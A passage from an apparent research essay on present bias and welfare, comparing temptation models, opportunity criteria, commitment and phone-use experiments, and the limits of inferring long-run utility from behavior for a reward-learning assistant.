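In this model, a person who arranges in advance not to smoke and then accepts a cigarette has the same preferences throughout. They prefer not to have cigarettes around, but they smoke when cigarettes are available. There are therefore no separate selves to rank, and Gul and Pesendorfer can say that the person is unambiguously better off without the temptation.

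If asked in advance, an assistant should help remove the option of skipping, which raises the menu's value from 1 to 4. Urging the person to exercise once they are tempted is much less useful, since someone who was going to resist anyway still loses the 3 by resisting. An assistant should also avoid introducing temptations, even ones it expects the person to resist.

The advice changes if the person is unsure what will be best. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) extends the model to people who expect temptation and also face this uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of an injury that would make u for exercising −12. Being forced to exercise is then worth ¾(4) + ¼(−12) = 0 on average. Keeping both options is worth ¾(1) + ¼(0) = 0.75, because an injured person would skip. The best contract would require the person to exercise unless injured.

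The formula also assumes that only the strongest temptation on a menu matters. Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula partly from a condition called Set Betweenness, under which the combination of two menus is never better than both or worse than both. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue in *Temptation–Driven Preferences* that this condition excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For example, someone who can resist either a television series or an invitation to the pub might find an evening with both harder than an evening with either.

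Gul and Pesendorfer defend their approach mainly by arguing that choices can test its claims about welfare. If the model implies that a policy would make someone better off, that person should be willing to choose it. A smoker might support a permanent cigarette tax before temptation arises, then oppose it when a cigarette is within reach. Gul and Pesendorfer treat a tax adopted before temptation and a tax adopted during it as different policies, and only the first helps the smoker. They object that the long-run criterion can justify a tax the smoker would reject, and that the multi-self Pareto criterion can rule out a tax the smoker would support.

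Their method does not assume that immediate rewards are the problem. If someone paid in advance to avoid having a larger, later reward available, that reward would count as the temptation. But u still comes from choices the person makes before temptation arises, so a critic who distrusts judgments made in advance has as much reason to distrust u as to distrust V.

### What choices among menus leave out

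Kőszegi and Rabin reply in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that choices among menus cannot reveal welfare without further assumptions. They imagine a person who would be happier without access to candy but never chooses to give up that access, because doing so would mean admitting weakness.

In the gym example, suppose a person gets 4 from having exercise as their only option if someone else arranges it, but feels 3.5 units of shame if they arrange it themselves. They would get 0.5 from giving up the option of skipping and 1 from keeping it, so they keep it. An analyst who followed Gul and Pesendorfer would conclude that the person is no worse off with the option, although the person would gain 3 if someone else removed it.

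A naive person who expected no temptation would also see no reason to give up the option. Kőszegi and Rabin note that simple choices cannot distinguish this person from one who foresees the temptation but is ashamed to guard against it. An assistant might help the naive person by predicting the temptation, but the ashamed person already expects it.

Some defenders of choice-based welfare analysis have reached a similar conclusion. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky's *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024) finds in experiments on social preferences that standard methods, including those that use choices among menus, mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on what else they could have chosen. The paper proposes combining choices with people's reports of how they feel.

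A defender of the long-run criterion can include the cost of self-control in period utility. Exercising under a contract and exercising by willpower then count as different outcomes. In this example, V assigns them values of 4 and 1, the same as the menu formula. This preserves the criterion, but a learner cannot apply it correctly if its reward function depends only on what the person did, and not on what else they could have done.

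### Opportunity instead of preference satisfaction

In *The opportunity criterion*, Robert Sugden (2004) counts any expansion of a person's options as an improvement, even if the person would never use the new ones. He starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. His criterion does not measure how well outcomes satisfy preferences, and it does not require those preferences to be coherent.

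Sugden's reasons are partly psychological. As Thoma reports, he thinks that a change of context often changes what people choose by directing their attention to different features of the options. For instance, shoppers are more likely to pick an item placed at eye level. The same psychological process explains what they pick when the item is somewhere else, so it gives no reason to call one choice rational and the other an error. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes the failures of standard choice theory as systemic and suspects that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences.

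His view of who should receive an economist's advice matters as much for a reward learner. In Thoma's account, he addresses recommendations to individual citizens, not to a planner who acts on their behalf, and each citizen must be able to see that a proposal serves their own interests. A learner built on this view would tell the person what they can do and how. Its report would not need to include β or a ranking of E, S and H. An assistant could use such a report to find options the person had not noticed, remove obstacles and oppose restrictions.

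This is the reverse of Gul and Pesendorfer's advice. They value the menu with only exercise at 4 and the menu with both options at 1, while under Sugden's criterion the person has more opportunity with both. It is also unclear whether a binding contract would add anything. Sugden treats the person as a continuing agent, who could already reach E by joining and then exercising. The contract gives the person no new outcome and removes one in period 2.

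The criterion also conflicts with the long-run and Pareto criteria, which both rank S below H. Suppose a gym opens in a town that had none. A naive person who previously stayed home now joins and skips, moving from H to S. By Sugden's criterion, the person has still gained, because they could have ignored the gym or used it. A defender of V can object that, by the same criterion, a business that profits entirely from its customers' false forecasts also expands their opportunities.

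Sugden can answer that people are responsible for how they use their options. This answer is less persuasive for someone who would pay to lose an option, since that person does not see more opportunity as better. Lever writes in a master's thesis on this problem that Sugden accepts that self-control problems exist but claims that people rarely acknowledge having them. Lever objects that Sugden defines these problems narrowly and looks only at how many people take steps to constrain themselves.

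Comparing opportunities is also difficult when neither set of options contains the other. If a town replaces its gym with a swimming pool, people lose one option and gain another. Sugden has extended his criterion to allow some comparisons of the extent of opportunity. But in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he still gives opportunity priority over welfare and over parts of well-being such as health. An assistant that followed him could not choose the pool on the ground that swimming would do the person more good.

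It would also have to decide which of thousands of options to mention. It could predict which ones the person is likely to want and show those first, without claiming that they are better. That would again require a model of choice, but only to predict behavior.

### Could the patient preference be the mistake?

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, economists who oppose paternalism based on behavioral research, argue that when two of a person's preferences conflict, the conflict alone does not show which one is mistaken. This argument does not require replacing welfare with opportunity.

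The person's preferences in the gym example can be made consistent in more than one way, and requiring consistency does not tell an analyst which to choose. Setting β to 1 makes the person join and exercise. If the person instead discounted by half at every step, so that utility two periods ahead counted for a quarter, then in period 1 E would be worth 9 + 2 + 5 = 16, S would be worth 16.5 and H would be worth 17.5. This person would stay home, never change their mind and have no use for a contract. With a constant discount factor, exercising comes out best when the factor is above about 0.74, and staying home comes out best when it is lower.

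The risk of exploitation doesn't justify ranking one self above another either. Some philosophers argue that people with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, as when a gym sells memberships to people who will never use them, but both repairs protect the person from this. Thoma adds that even if a perfectly rational person would settle on one consistent ranking to avoid exploitation, an arbitrary choice between rankings would not show what is better for the actual person.

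A defender of the long-run criterion can reply that the impatient repair fits poorly with the person's other decisions. O'Donoghue and Rabin's calculation showed that even a discount of 1 percent a day would leave almost no concern for next year, and the impatient repair discounts by half at every step. The patient repair only has to overrule decisions with something immediate at stake. This reply counts against the most impatient repair, but a compromise, or no repair at all, could still be right.

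Rizzo and Whitman also argue that the patient self can err by denying itself too much. Suppose someone has a bottle of wine that would give 10 units of pleasure tonight and loses 10 percent of its quality each week. This person overweights the future, with a β of 1.2. Next week's wine is worth 9, which feels like 10.8, so they save it, expecting to drink it then. They do the same every week, and after seven weeks the wine has lost more than half its value. Drinking the wine tonight maximizes V, but a learner whose designer allowed only values of β up to 1 could not infer that this person overweights the future.

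The criterion doesn't help when the plan itself is too self-denying. Suppose someone plans every Sunday to work every evening that week, but goes out with friends each evening instead. A beta-delta learner will fit a β below 1 and report that the person should work. But if the person gives their career too much weight whenever they plan ahead, V includes that error.

Rizzo and Whitman give another argument against correcting people's preferences in their 2020 book *Escaping Paternalism*, which Thoma quotes. If people form preferences only when they choose, they argue, an analyst has no "Archimedean point", or fixed standard, for calling a choice deficient. Thoma answers that the more basic desires behind people's preferences, such as desires for health or comfort, can serve as the standard.

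This answer works well for the naive person's purchase. They join the gym to get fit but will not get fit, so the fee is wasted by the standard of almost any set of desires. The answer is less helpful for deciding whether to exercise in period 2, because the person wants both comfort now and health later, and those desires may not determine how to trade one against the other. Thoma, who accepts that such questions can lack a definite answer, also worries about correcting mistakes of means. If an adviser should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it is unclear why the adviser may overrule them when they are only wrong about how to get what they want.

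Under Rizzo and Whitman's argument, an assistant can still warn a naive buyer that they will probably not go, since H is better than S at any constant discount factor. It can also point out that the buyer's choices don't match their plans and let them decide which to change, but the argument gives it no reason to press for exercise.

### Authority over one's own time

Even if everything the learner infers is right, one can ask why any other self should decide how the person spends period 2. Rasmusen calls it natural to assume that each self controls the decisions made while it exists. To show the danger of giving an earlier self control, he describes someone who commits to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen next year so that they can boast about it at a party tonight. If the boast is worth 3 and the climb −5, a person with a β of 1/2 will commit, because the plan is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5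 to them tonight. V is 3 − 5 = −2, so the example counts against U₁ much more than against V.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit offered a more general reason to take the present self's side. Under the theory that a rational person pursues their own long-term interest, people must care equally about every part of their lives but may care less about other people. Parfit asked why reasons should depend on who a person is but not on when they are acting. If people may disregard a desire because it is someone else's, perhaps they may also disregard one of their own because they do not have it now.

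Parfit also argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, which comes in degrees. A person may be only weakly connected to the self they will be in forty years, and Parfit thought it might not be irrational to care less about that self.

The weakening of connections between a person's present and future selves is a poor defense of β. These connections weaken gradually, so they might justify a discount that grows with time, as δ's does. β discounts tomorrow by the same factor as a day forty years away, although a person is almost as closely connected to tomorrow's self as to today's. A defender of the extra weight on the present has to rely on Parfit's question about the time of acting, in which the present is special however close tomorrow is.

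Parfit thought that if a future self is in some ways like another person, serious imprudence may be morally wrong, even if it is not irrational. His example is a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering decades later. Parfit thought that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, and that this strengthens the case for intervening, since the boy's choice is no longer purely his own affair. The philosopher Catherine Wilson likewise finds that prudence sometimes has a moral dimension because it involves a relation between a present self and a future one.

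How much this duty demands depends on whether the present self would be causing harm or only failing to provide a benefit. In Rasmusen's smoking example, the smoker gains 1 unit of pleasure and imposes 1.2 units of harm on a later self, which would usually be wrong if the victim were someone else. In the gym example, skipping leaves the period-3 self at its ordinary level of 10. Exercising would raise it to 20 but leave the person 6 units worse off now. Many people think it is morally permissible to refuse such a sacrifice for a stranger. An assistant could follow Parfit and help prevent the smoking without pressing the person to exercise. To do so, it would need to know what counts as the ordinary level, as well as how the outcomes compare.

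The duties may also run in both directions. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends a theory of prudence that combines an obligation to preserve one's future agency, a right to an open present, and a forward-looking responsibility. With such a theory, we could condemn an addiction that leaves later selves unable to choose without requiring people to devote every hour to their future.

Other philosophers doubt that the present self is separate enough to own its time. In a 1989 reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard argued that a person has to think of themselves as one agent to act at all, because actions and projects extend into the future. A self that expects to be replaced before it can use a gym membership has little reason to buy one. *The Politics of the Self* contrasts people with imaginary beings whose successive parts don't concern themselves with one another. People make commitments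 about their future conduct and regret their past conduct, so they have reason to want some stability in what they value.

However, unity does not show which plan is best. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of authority in a practical commitment. Deliberative authority depends on answering other people's challenges, while executive authority concerns holding oneself together as an agent. A person might therefore have reason to keep an earlier resolution for the sake of unity, even if it was not especially wise. A learner would confuse the two kinds of authority if it treated every kept resolution as evidence of higher welfare.

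Suppose an assistant nonetheless gives each self full authority over its own period. This rule is simple, and the assistant can follow it without estimating β or V. In period 2 it does what the person asks, including helping them out of a contract they signed in period 1. But a sophisticated person who knows this will not rely on the contract, so they stay home, and the selves in periods 1 and 3 lose the outcome they prefer.

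## Can commitment, forecasts or regret show which self is right?

A person who signs a contract to exercise has foreseen the choice they would make in period 2, disliked it, and acted to prevent it. Their decision seems to settle which of their selves is right without an analyst's help. If a reward learner could rely on such decisions to settle that question, it would need no further argument about welfare.

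Suppose a person chooses one way in advance and another way on the spot. Bernheim and Rangel explain that a choice about which of the two should count, which they call a meta-choice, must also be made in advance. Because the meta-choice is itself a distant choice, it cannot show whether distant choices are better guides than immediate ones.

In the gym example, suppose we ask the person in period 0 whether the period-1 self or the period-2 self should decide about exercise. With β halving everything, E is worth 16.5 and S is worth 14.5, so the person chooses the period-1 self. A learner that had already fitted the model could have predicted this answer, because it follows from β and the period utilities, which are the same whether β is a lapse or the early plan is a mistake. The answer is equally probable under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it leaves their relative probability unchanged.

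Asking the question later has the opposite defect. In period 2 the person prefers to skip and will want the present self to decide.

An analyst could look for a further choice about whether to trust the meta-choice, but Bernheim and Rangel see "no logical stopping point" to that search. The higher choices might also form a cycle, or each might contradict the one below it. In their framework, a meta-choice is another choice situation, and adding it to the welfare-relevant domain can remove comparisons from P* but never create any. To gain a comparison, the analyst must also discard the choice that conflicts with the meta-choice, which assumes that the meta-choice has more authority.

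### Evidence that escapes the regress

Evidence that a person misunderstood their options can discredit a choice without requiring us to compare the values of different selves. According to Bernheim and Rangel, the person may have attended to only a few of the options, forgotten a fact that links a choice to its result, forecast the result wrongly, or learned too slowly from experience. They would accept brain scans or a simple test of what the person knew as evidence.

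They would also accept the person's own report of having overlooked or misunderstood something. A member who says "I skipped because I thought the gym closed at six" has given a reason to disregard the skipped session. Saying "I skipped because I was weak" sides with the plan without giving such a reason.

This kind of evidence can also count against the earlier self, as it does when someone joins because they underestimate how unpleasant exercise is.

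In a footnote, Bernheim and Rangel also allow for evidence of impairments that stop people from doing what they want to do. Suppose that on the sofa in period 2, the member thinks exercising is the better option and still does not go. U₂ would then predict that self's behavior but not reflect its judgment, and the case for V would no longer rest on choices made in advance. But the skipped session alone cannot show that this happened, and a person who says on the sofa that they ought to go may only be repeating the plan.

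### Measuring β and β̂ with dull work

Economists have tried to measure both present bias and awareness of it by paying people to do tedious tasks. To estimate β, they compare how much work people choose for today with how much they choose for a later day. To estimate β̂, they ask people to predict what they will choose when that day comes.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do immediately and on future dates at a range of wages. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. They mostly failed to predict this difference. The published estimates imply that they understood no more than 24 percent of their present bias, which would put β̂ at about 0.96 or higher. Another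 version of the abstract gives a range of 9 to 18 percent.

A shorter online experiment found more awareness. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, recruited 138 people to spend three days typing strings of characters. They analyzed 80 of them, excluding those who dropped out, never varied their answers, or broke basic rules most often, such as doing at least as much work for a higher wage. Participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted they would choose 10 percent fewer. Estimates for effort were 0.70 to 0.79 for β and 0.80 to 0.88 for β̂. The gap between 14 and 10 percent was not statistically significant, so that comparison does not rule out full awareness.

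Augenblick and Rabin's method assumes that people have the same β, and the same β̂, for effort and for money. Cerrone and colleagues avoided this assumption by paying everyone on the third day, so that pay was sometimes immediate and sometimes delayed. They found almost no present bias over money on average, with 41 participants leaning toward the present and 39 toward the future. When they reanalyzed their data under Augenblick and Rabin's assumption, the estimates of β and β̂ were closer together, making participants look more aware of their present bias than they were. The assumption therefore does not readily explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little awareness.

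Predictions are also hard to collect without influencing behavior. A participant offered a large bonus for predicting correctly can predict that they will work hard and then do so to win the bonus, which turns the prediction into a commitment. Cerrone and colleagues therefore kept the bonus to 20 pence, at the risk that people would answer carelessly.

The size of β may depend on how certain the consequences are. In the three-day experiment, a random draw picked one of the 15 decisions that applied to the last day, so each had only a small chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a decision was certain as well as immediate. Experiments that select one decision at random may therefore underestimate present bias,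 and a β estimated in one setting may not be right for a reward learner in another.

None of this research shows that wanting to work less today is a mistake. As with the naive person's gym membership, the prediction errors discredit only the choices that depend on them, such as accepting a long project because one wrongly expects to work hard on Friday.

Augenblick and Rabin also report evidence of projection bias, in which people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. A worker who turns down next week's tasks because they feel tired now is making this mistake, so deciding in advance does not guarantee good judgment.

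### Correct forecasts without self-knowledge

Even an accurate forecast does not prove that someone knows their own β. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) model a person who never stops believing they are less present-biased than they are. When their behavior surprises them, they change their beliefs about something else.

In a simplified example, a cigarette does 4 units of harm later and gives 3 units of pleasure on some occasions and 1.5 on others. The smoker has a β of 1/2 but thinks it is 1. They expect never to smoke, since 4 is more than 3. In the moment, though, the harm feels like 2, so they smoke on the better occasions. To explain this, they decide that the harm must be below 3, perhaps 2.5. The harm then feels like 1.25, so they start to smoke on the worse occasions too, and they explain this by lowering their estimate again, to 1.4.

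They now predict their behavior perfectly, because somebody who gave full weight to a harm of 1.4 would smoke on both kinds of occasion, as they do. A researcher who compared their predictions with their behavior would call them sophisticated, although they are still entirely naive about β. Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication".

The error shows up when circumstances change. Suppose a new policy adds a later cost of 1.8 to each cigarette. The smoker thinks the total cost is 3.2 and expects to quit. But when deciding whether to smoke, they feel that cost as only 1.6, so they give up only the less enjoyable cigarettes.

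The smoker's false belief about harm is the kind of evidence that avoids the regress. On the worse occasions, the smoker gets 1.5 units of pleasure, and the true harm of 4 would feel like 2 after β is applied. If the smoker knew the true harm, even the present self would put the cigarette down, so a learner can call that cigarette a mistake without favoring the long-run self. The better occasions remain in dispute, because 3 units of pleasure outweigh a harm that feels like 2 but not a harm of 4.

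Heidhues and colleagues use this argument to reinterpret a study of payday-loan borrowers by Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman. If borrowers learned about their present bias, β̂ should fall toward their true β as they gained experience. In the model of apparent sophistication, the measured β instead rises toward β̂. Heidhues and colleagues argue that their model better fits the findings for experienced borrowers, and that these borrowers also mispredicted how they would respond to new incentives. On this reading, the estimates understate experienced borrowers' present bias and make their situation look better than it is. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested apparent sophistication directly.

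Correcting someone's self-image need not raise V. In another case they describe, a naive person keeps putting off work and wrongly concludes that they are usually very busy. On an ordinary day, the person therefore thinks they have more free time than usual, and may do as much work as someone without present bias.

### Limits on phone use

A field experiment on phone use gives the clearest evidence that many people want limits on their own later choices. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Some could use an app to set daily time limits, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78 percent of them set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks of the experiment. Access to the limits reduced time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat,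 web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

Participants who had no limits predicted their own use fairly well, underestimating it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. If the limits removed the whole effect of present bias, a fully naive person would have been wrong by roughly 22 minutes, so participants seem to have foreseen most of that effect. But the surveys reminded them of their recent use before asking for a prediction. Someone can repeat last month's figure without knowing why it is so high, as in the smoker's case.

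Allcott and colleagues also measured awareness by offering people a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use and asking how much the offer was worth to them. In the gym example, a bonus of 3 units in period 3 for exercising would make exercise worth 15.5 in period 2, compared with 15 for skipping. For the period-1 self, the offer raises the value of membership from 19 to 22.5, a gain of 3.5, although the bonus alone counts for only 1.5. A person who expected no present bias would never value a bonus at more than the payment itself. In the experiment, 24 percent of participants said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted to give themselves an incentive.

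A learner can't determine from either measure which self to believe. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, so the self who set the limit never had to put the phone down because of it. This is an example of the regress. The 78 percent figure measures how many people want to restrict tomorrow's use, not whether any of them would have accepted a limit that started immediately.

The experiment weakens one argument against the long-run self, that people planning ahead forget how much they value something in the moment. Participants lived with their phone limits for weeks, and most kept them even though they could have removed them for the following day. If they had set the limits only because they had forgotten how much they enjoyed their phones, the first few evenings should have reminded them. A critic can still say that they remembered the pleasure but gave it too little weight.

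It also revealed inattention that may count against choices made in the moment. The bonus group used their phones less even after the bonus ended, which suggests that phone use is a habit, and participants predicted this correctly. Yet people who knew that the bonus was coming cut down beforehand by only 12 percent as much as they would have if they had acted on what they knew. Bernheim and Rangel accept inattention as a reason to doubt a choice, but correcting this inattention to habit would not change β.

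Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and calculated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes, or 31 percent, of daily use. They have since presented the experiment to policymakers in a brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). The Hamilton Project (2026), which published the brief, reports that addiction drives about one-third of social media use. That estimate concerns how long people would use social media if they followed their plans. Someone who trusts choices made in the moment could accept it and still deny that those 48 minutes make anyone worse off.

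The sample and setting also limit what the figures can show. Participants volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues suspect the effect would have been smaller without that encouragement.

### Who accepts a commitment

Accepting a commitment does not prove that someone foresees their present bias. A person may accept an unfamiliar contract because they misjudge its value, or because they think the experimenter wants them to. Carrera and colleagues offered people contracts to exercise and found that both factors can affect who signs up. Suppose a contract would leave someone 1 unit worse off, but their estimate of its value is equally likely to be 2 units too high or 2 units too low. They will accept it when their estimate is too high, which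 is half the time.

Allcott and colleagues think these problems affect their own results less. Their participants used the limits for 12 weeks instead of signing up once, and those who set limits also tended to show awareness of self-control problems on other measures. The bonus method, which does not require anyone to accept a restriction, implied even larger perceived self-control problems.

According to Cerrone and colleagues, Carrera and colleagues also found that making people more aware of their present bias can reduce the demand for commitment. The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose a contract imposes an immediate penalty of 0.8 for skipping. With a β of 1/2, the period-2 self prefers to skip by 1 unit, so the penalty is too small to work. But a person with a higher β̂ may think it is large enough. They expect to prefer skipping by 6 − 10β̂ units, which is only 0.5 when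 β̂ is 0.55, less than the penalty.

| β̂ | Expects in period 2 | Accepts the contract? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | To skip despite the penalty | No | Stays home |
| 0.55 | To exercise because of the penalty | Yes | Joins, skips and pays |
| 1 | To exercise without a penalty | Sees no need for it | Joins and skips |

The only person who wants this contract is the one for whom it won't work. They end up with period utilities of 9, 9.2 and 10, which is worse than joining and skipping without a contract. If they knew their true β, they would refuse the contract and stay home. A learner that treated acceptance as a sign of self-knowledge would rank the two people in the wrong order.

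In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that commitment with self-chosen penalties helps people who are fully sophisticated but can harm those who are partially naive, even if only slightly. In the gym example, a member with a β̂ of 0.51 expects any penalty above 0.9 to make them exercise. If they choose 0.95 to keep their loss small in case they fall ill, they will skip the gym and pay the penalty.

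So an analyst learns more about welfare from a failed contract than from a signed one. The person signed because they wrongly expected that signing would lead them to exercise. That mistake makes their signature unreliable evidence of their welfare, but it doesn't show whether they should have exercised.

### Why refusing commitment is weak evidence

Critics of the long-run criterion sometimes point out that few people ask for commitment. They argue that if people had a patient self whose plans deserved protection, more of them would try to protect those plans. Allcott and colleagues note that take-up of phone limits was far higher than for almost all other commitment devices economists have studied, and that phone software is one of the few areas where businesses sell such devices.

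But naive people see no need for commitment, however strong their present bias. The naive gym member would turn down a binding contract that raised V from 29 to 33.

Sophisticated people may refuse a commitment contract because they value flexibility. Suppose the only contract available takes a deposit worth 12 units from anyone who skips exercise, even because of an injury. Let q be the chance of an injury that makes exercise impossible. A person who signs and then gets injured has period utilities of 9, −2 and 10, which the period-1 self values at 13. That self therefore values the contract at 21 − 8q and staying home at 20, so the person refuses if q is above 12.5 percent. By V, the contract is worth 33 − 16q and staying home is worth 30, so signing is better if q is below 18.75 percent. At 15 percent, a person who understands their present bias perfectly will refuse a contract that the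 long-run criterion recommends.

How much people will give up for commitment can also be misleading. The sophisticated member will give up at most 1 unit now for a riskless contract that raises V by 3 compared with staying home, because they apply β to its future benefits. Present bias therefore lowers the demand for commitment. Shame about needing a contract, or a dislike of resisting temptation, may also change that demand for reasons that have little to do with β.

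People without present bias also refuse commitment, so a refusal alone cannot distinguish them from the naive member or the one worried about injury.

### Regret and later endorsement

People make meta-choices in advance, so asking them afterward might seem better. Someone who planned to exercise and then skipped it has seen the decision from both sides, so their regret could seem like a fair judgment in favor of the plan.

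But the self who looks back also has its own point of view. In the gym example, it counts only the benefit of exercising. Suppose that exercise raised utility in period 3 by 5 instead of 10. The effort would then outweigh the benefit, and V would be 28 for exercising and 29 for skipping. The period-3 self would still prefer to have exercised, by 15 to 10, unless it gave the past effort more than five-sixths of its original weight. So people can regret skipping even when it was right by the long-run criterion, and even if they have no present bias.

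Regret is more informative when it comes with a reason. If the person says they forgot how much better they feel after a workout, they are reporting a mistaken forecast, which an analyst can check by asking them beforehand next time how they expect to feel. If they only wish they had gone, they have expressed the preference any period-3 self would have.

In the phone experiment, both the people with limits and those with the bonus later reported that they were less likely to use their phones longer than intended, lose sleep because of them or use them mindlessly, and that their screen time was closer to their ideal. These answers suggest that people were glad of the change, and the effects were larger for those who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down. But asking whether people used their phones "longer than intended" assumes that the intention is the right standard, and people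 form an ideal for their screen time when they are not using their phones.

Questions about how people feel do not depend on a plan in the same way. The bonus group scored higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they found it easier to concentrate and avoid distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. The results therefore give some support to the view that less phone use improved these people's lives, but only in some of the areas the index measured.

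How much such answers can settle depends on what well-being is. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norman, who pays an extra $100 in tax and assumes that the government wastes it. The money actually goes to flood victims he would gladly have helped, but he never hears about the flood. The tax makes Norman worse off if well-being is how a person feels, but it may make him better off if well-being is the world being as he wants it to be. Similarly, a person might feel calmer with less time online but care more about staying in touch with friends. A learner that maximized reported calm would then rely on a theory of welfare that the person may not share.

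Even if well-being is a matter of feeling, the reports would have to cover the right moments. They could help a learner estimate the period utilities, including how unpleasant it is when a limit takes effect. If people felt at least as good at that moment and better later, every self would gain and nobody would need to choose among them. If they felt worse at first and better the next morning, the learner would still have to decide how much the first moment should count. Participants answered three questions a week by text message, too few to tell these cases apart.

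## What observed behavior reveals about long-run utility

If a designer accepts long-run utility, V, as the measure of a person's good, the learner must still infer V from the person's behavior alone. The gym example has supplied the payoffs so far, but a learner that has to infer them can fit the person's behavior perfectly and still recommend the wrong outcome, even if β and δ are given.

### What choice frequencies reveal

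Skalse and Abate ask how much a reward learner with unlimited data could infer about someone who does not discount exponentially. They model naive and sophisticated people, as well as a resolute person, who makes a plan at the start and follows it even if their later selves would prefer something else. In the gym example, a resolute person joins and exercises, as someone bound by a contract would.

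The model adds the same noise that Evans and colleagues use, known as softmax, so the probability of each action is proportional to exp(α × Q), where Q is the value the person sees in that action. For any two actions a and b available in the same situation,

ln [P(a)/P(b)] = α × [Q(a) − Q(b)]

Unlimited observation of a person's behavior would therefore reveal how much more they value one action than another in each situation. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated people, it would reveal nothing else. Two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when, in each situation, switching between them changes every available action's value by the same amount.

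If the person discounts exponentially, observed behavior is enough to advise them in the same setting, because the action with the highest Q is also the best one. With present bias, Q depends on β, and the learner needs to know which action would be best without it.

### Two sets of payoffs for the same behavior

The gym example shows the problem. Relative to the baseline utility of 10, joining is worth −1, the effort of exercising −6 and the later benefit +10, while staying home and skipping are worth 0. As before, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. Here α is 1, and the learner knows all three parameters and whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

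In period 1, the naive person expects to exercise if they join, so they value joining at −1 + ½(−6 + 10) = 1 and staying home at 0. They join with probability 0.73. In period 2, they value exercising at −6 + ½(10) = −1 and skipping at 0, so they exercise with probability 0.27.

A second person has the same β but enjoys joining (+1), finds exercise mildly unpleasant (−1), and gets no later benefit from it. In period 1 they plan to join and skip, which is worth 1, and in period 2 they value exercising at −1. They therefore join and exercise with the same probabilities as the first person, so an observer could never tell the two apart, however much behavior they saw. Yet the best outcome under V is for the first person to join and exercise, which is worth 3, and for the second to join and skip, which is worth 1.

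A sophisticated person with the original payoffs expects to skip, so they value joining at −1. (In Skalse and Abate's version, the person ignores the noise in their own later choices.) A second person, who also has a payoff of −1 for joining but loses 1 by exercising and gains nothing from it, will behave the same way. According to V, this second person should stay home.

| Person | Joining, effort, benefit | Value of joining over staying home | Value of exercising over skipping | Best by V |
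|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, original payoffs | −1, −6, +10 | 1 | −1 | Join and exercise |
| Naive, alternative payoffs | +1, −1, 0 | 1 | −1 | Join and skip |
| Sophisticated, original payoffs | −1, −6, +10 | −1 | −1 | Join and exercise |
| Sophisticated, alternative payoffs | −1, −1, 0 | −1 | −1 | Stay home |

The result still holds if the sophisticated person accounts for their own noise. If they know that they will exercise 27 percent of the time, they value joining at about −0.46 with the original payoffs. They value it the same if the payoffs are instead −0.33 for joining, −1 for effort and 0 for the benefit of exercise, and with these payoffs staying home is still best.

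Exercise has no delayed benefit under either set of alternative payoffs, so the selves don't disagree about it. A learner can therefore know a person's β exactly without knowing whether it ever leads them to make a choice that is a mistake according to V. The problem is worse if the learner doesn't know β, because the alternative payoffs produce the same behavior at any β, including 1. We found it hard to explain joining and then skipping without present bias only because we assumed that joining was a nuisance.

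### How far the problem extends

Skalse and Abate prove two general results about settings that always end after a limited number of steps. One of them, Theorem 8, compares the discounting that produced the behavior with the discounting the designer wants to use instead. If the two differ at even one delay that can occur, there is a setting in which the data leave the reward too ambiguous to determine which behavior is best under the designer's discounting.

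The proof uses a choice between a payoff now and a payoff later. Suppose β is 1/2 and δ is 1, and we add 2 units to the option that pays now and 4 units to the one that pays tomorrow. The person values each option 2 units more, so their behavior does not change. But V rises by 2 for the option that pays now and by 4 for the one that pays tomorrow. Large enough additions or subtractions in the same ratio can reverse which option V ranks higher.

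Theorem 9 shows that for any true reward function, another one produces the same behavior but has a different best policy under V. The theorem covers nearly every setting, since the person only has to be able to make at least one later situation more or less likely, as they can by joining a gym. It also requires the person's discounting to differ from V's over the first step. In the β-δ model, the person weights the next period at βδ relative to the present, while V weights it at δ, so this condition holds for everyone with present bias (β < 1).

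The proof finds the second function by making a situation more attractive to enter and less attractive to be in. In the gym example, suppose we add 4 units to joining and subtract 8 from whatever a member does in period 2. Joining is then worth +3, exercising −14 and skipping −8, while the benefit stays at +10. The naive person still values joining at 3 + ½(−14 + 10) = 1, and the sophisticated person still values it at 3 + ½(−8) = −1. In period 2, exercising is still 1 unit worse than skipping. But joining and exercising is now worth −1 under V, so staying home is best for both people.

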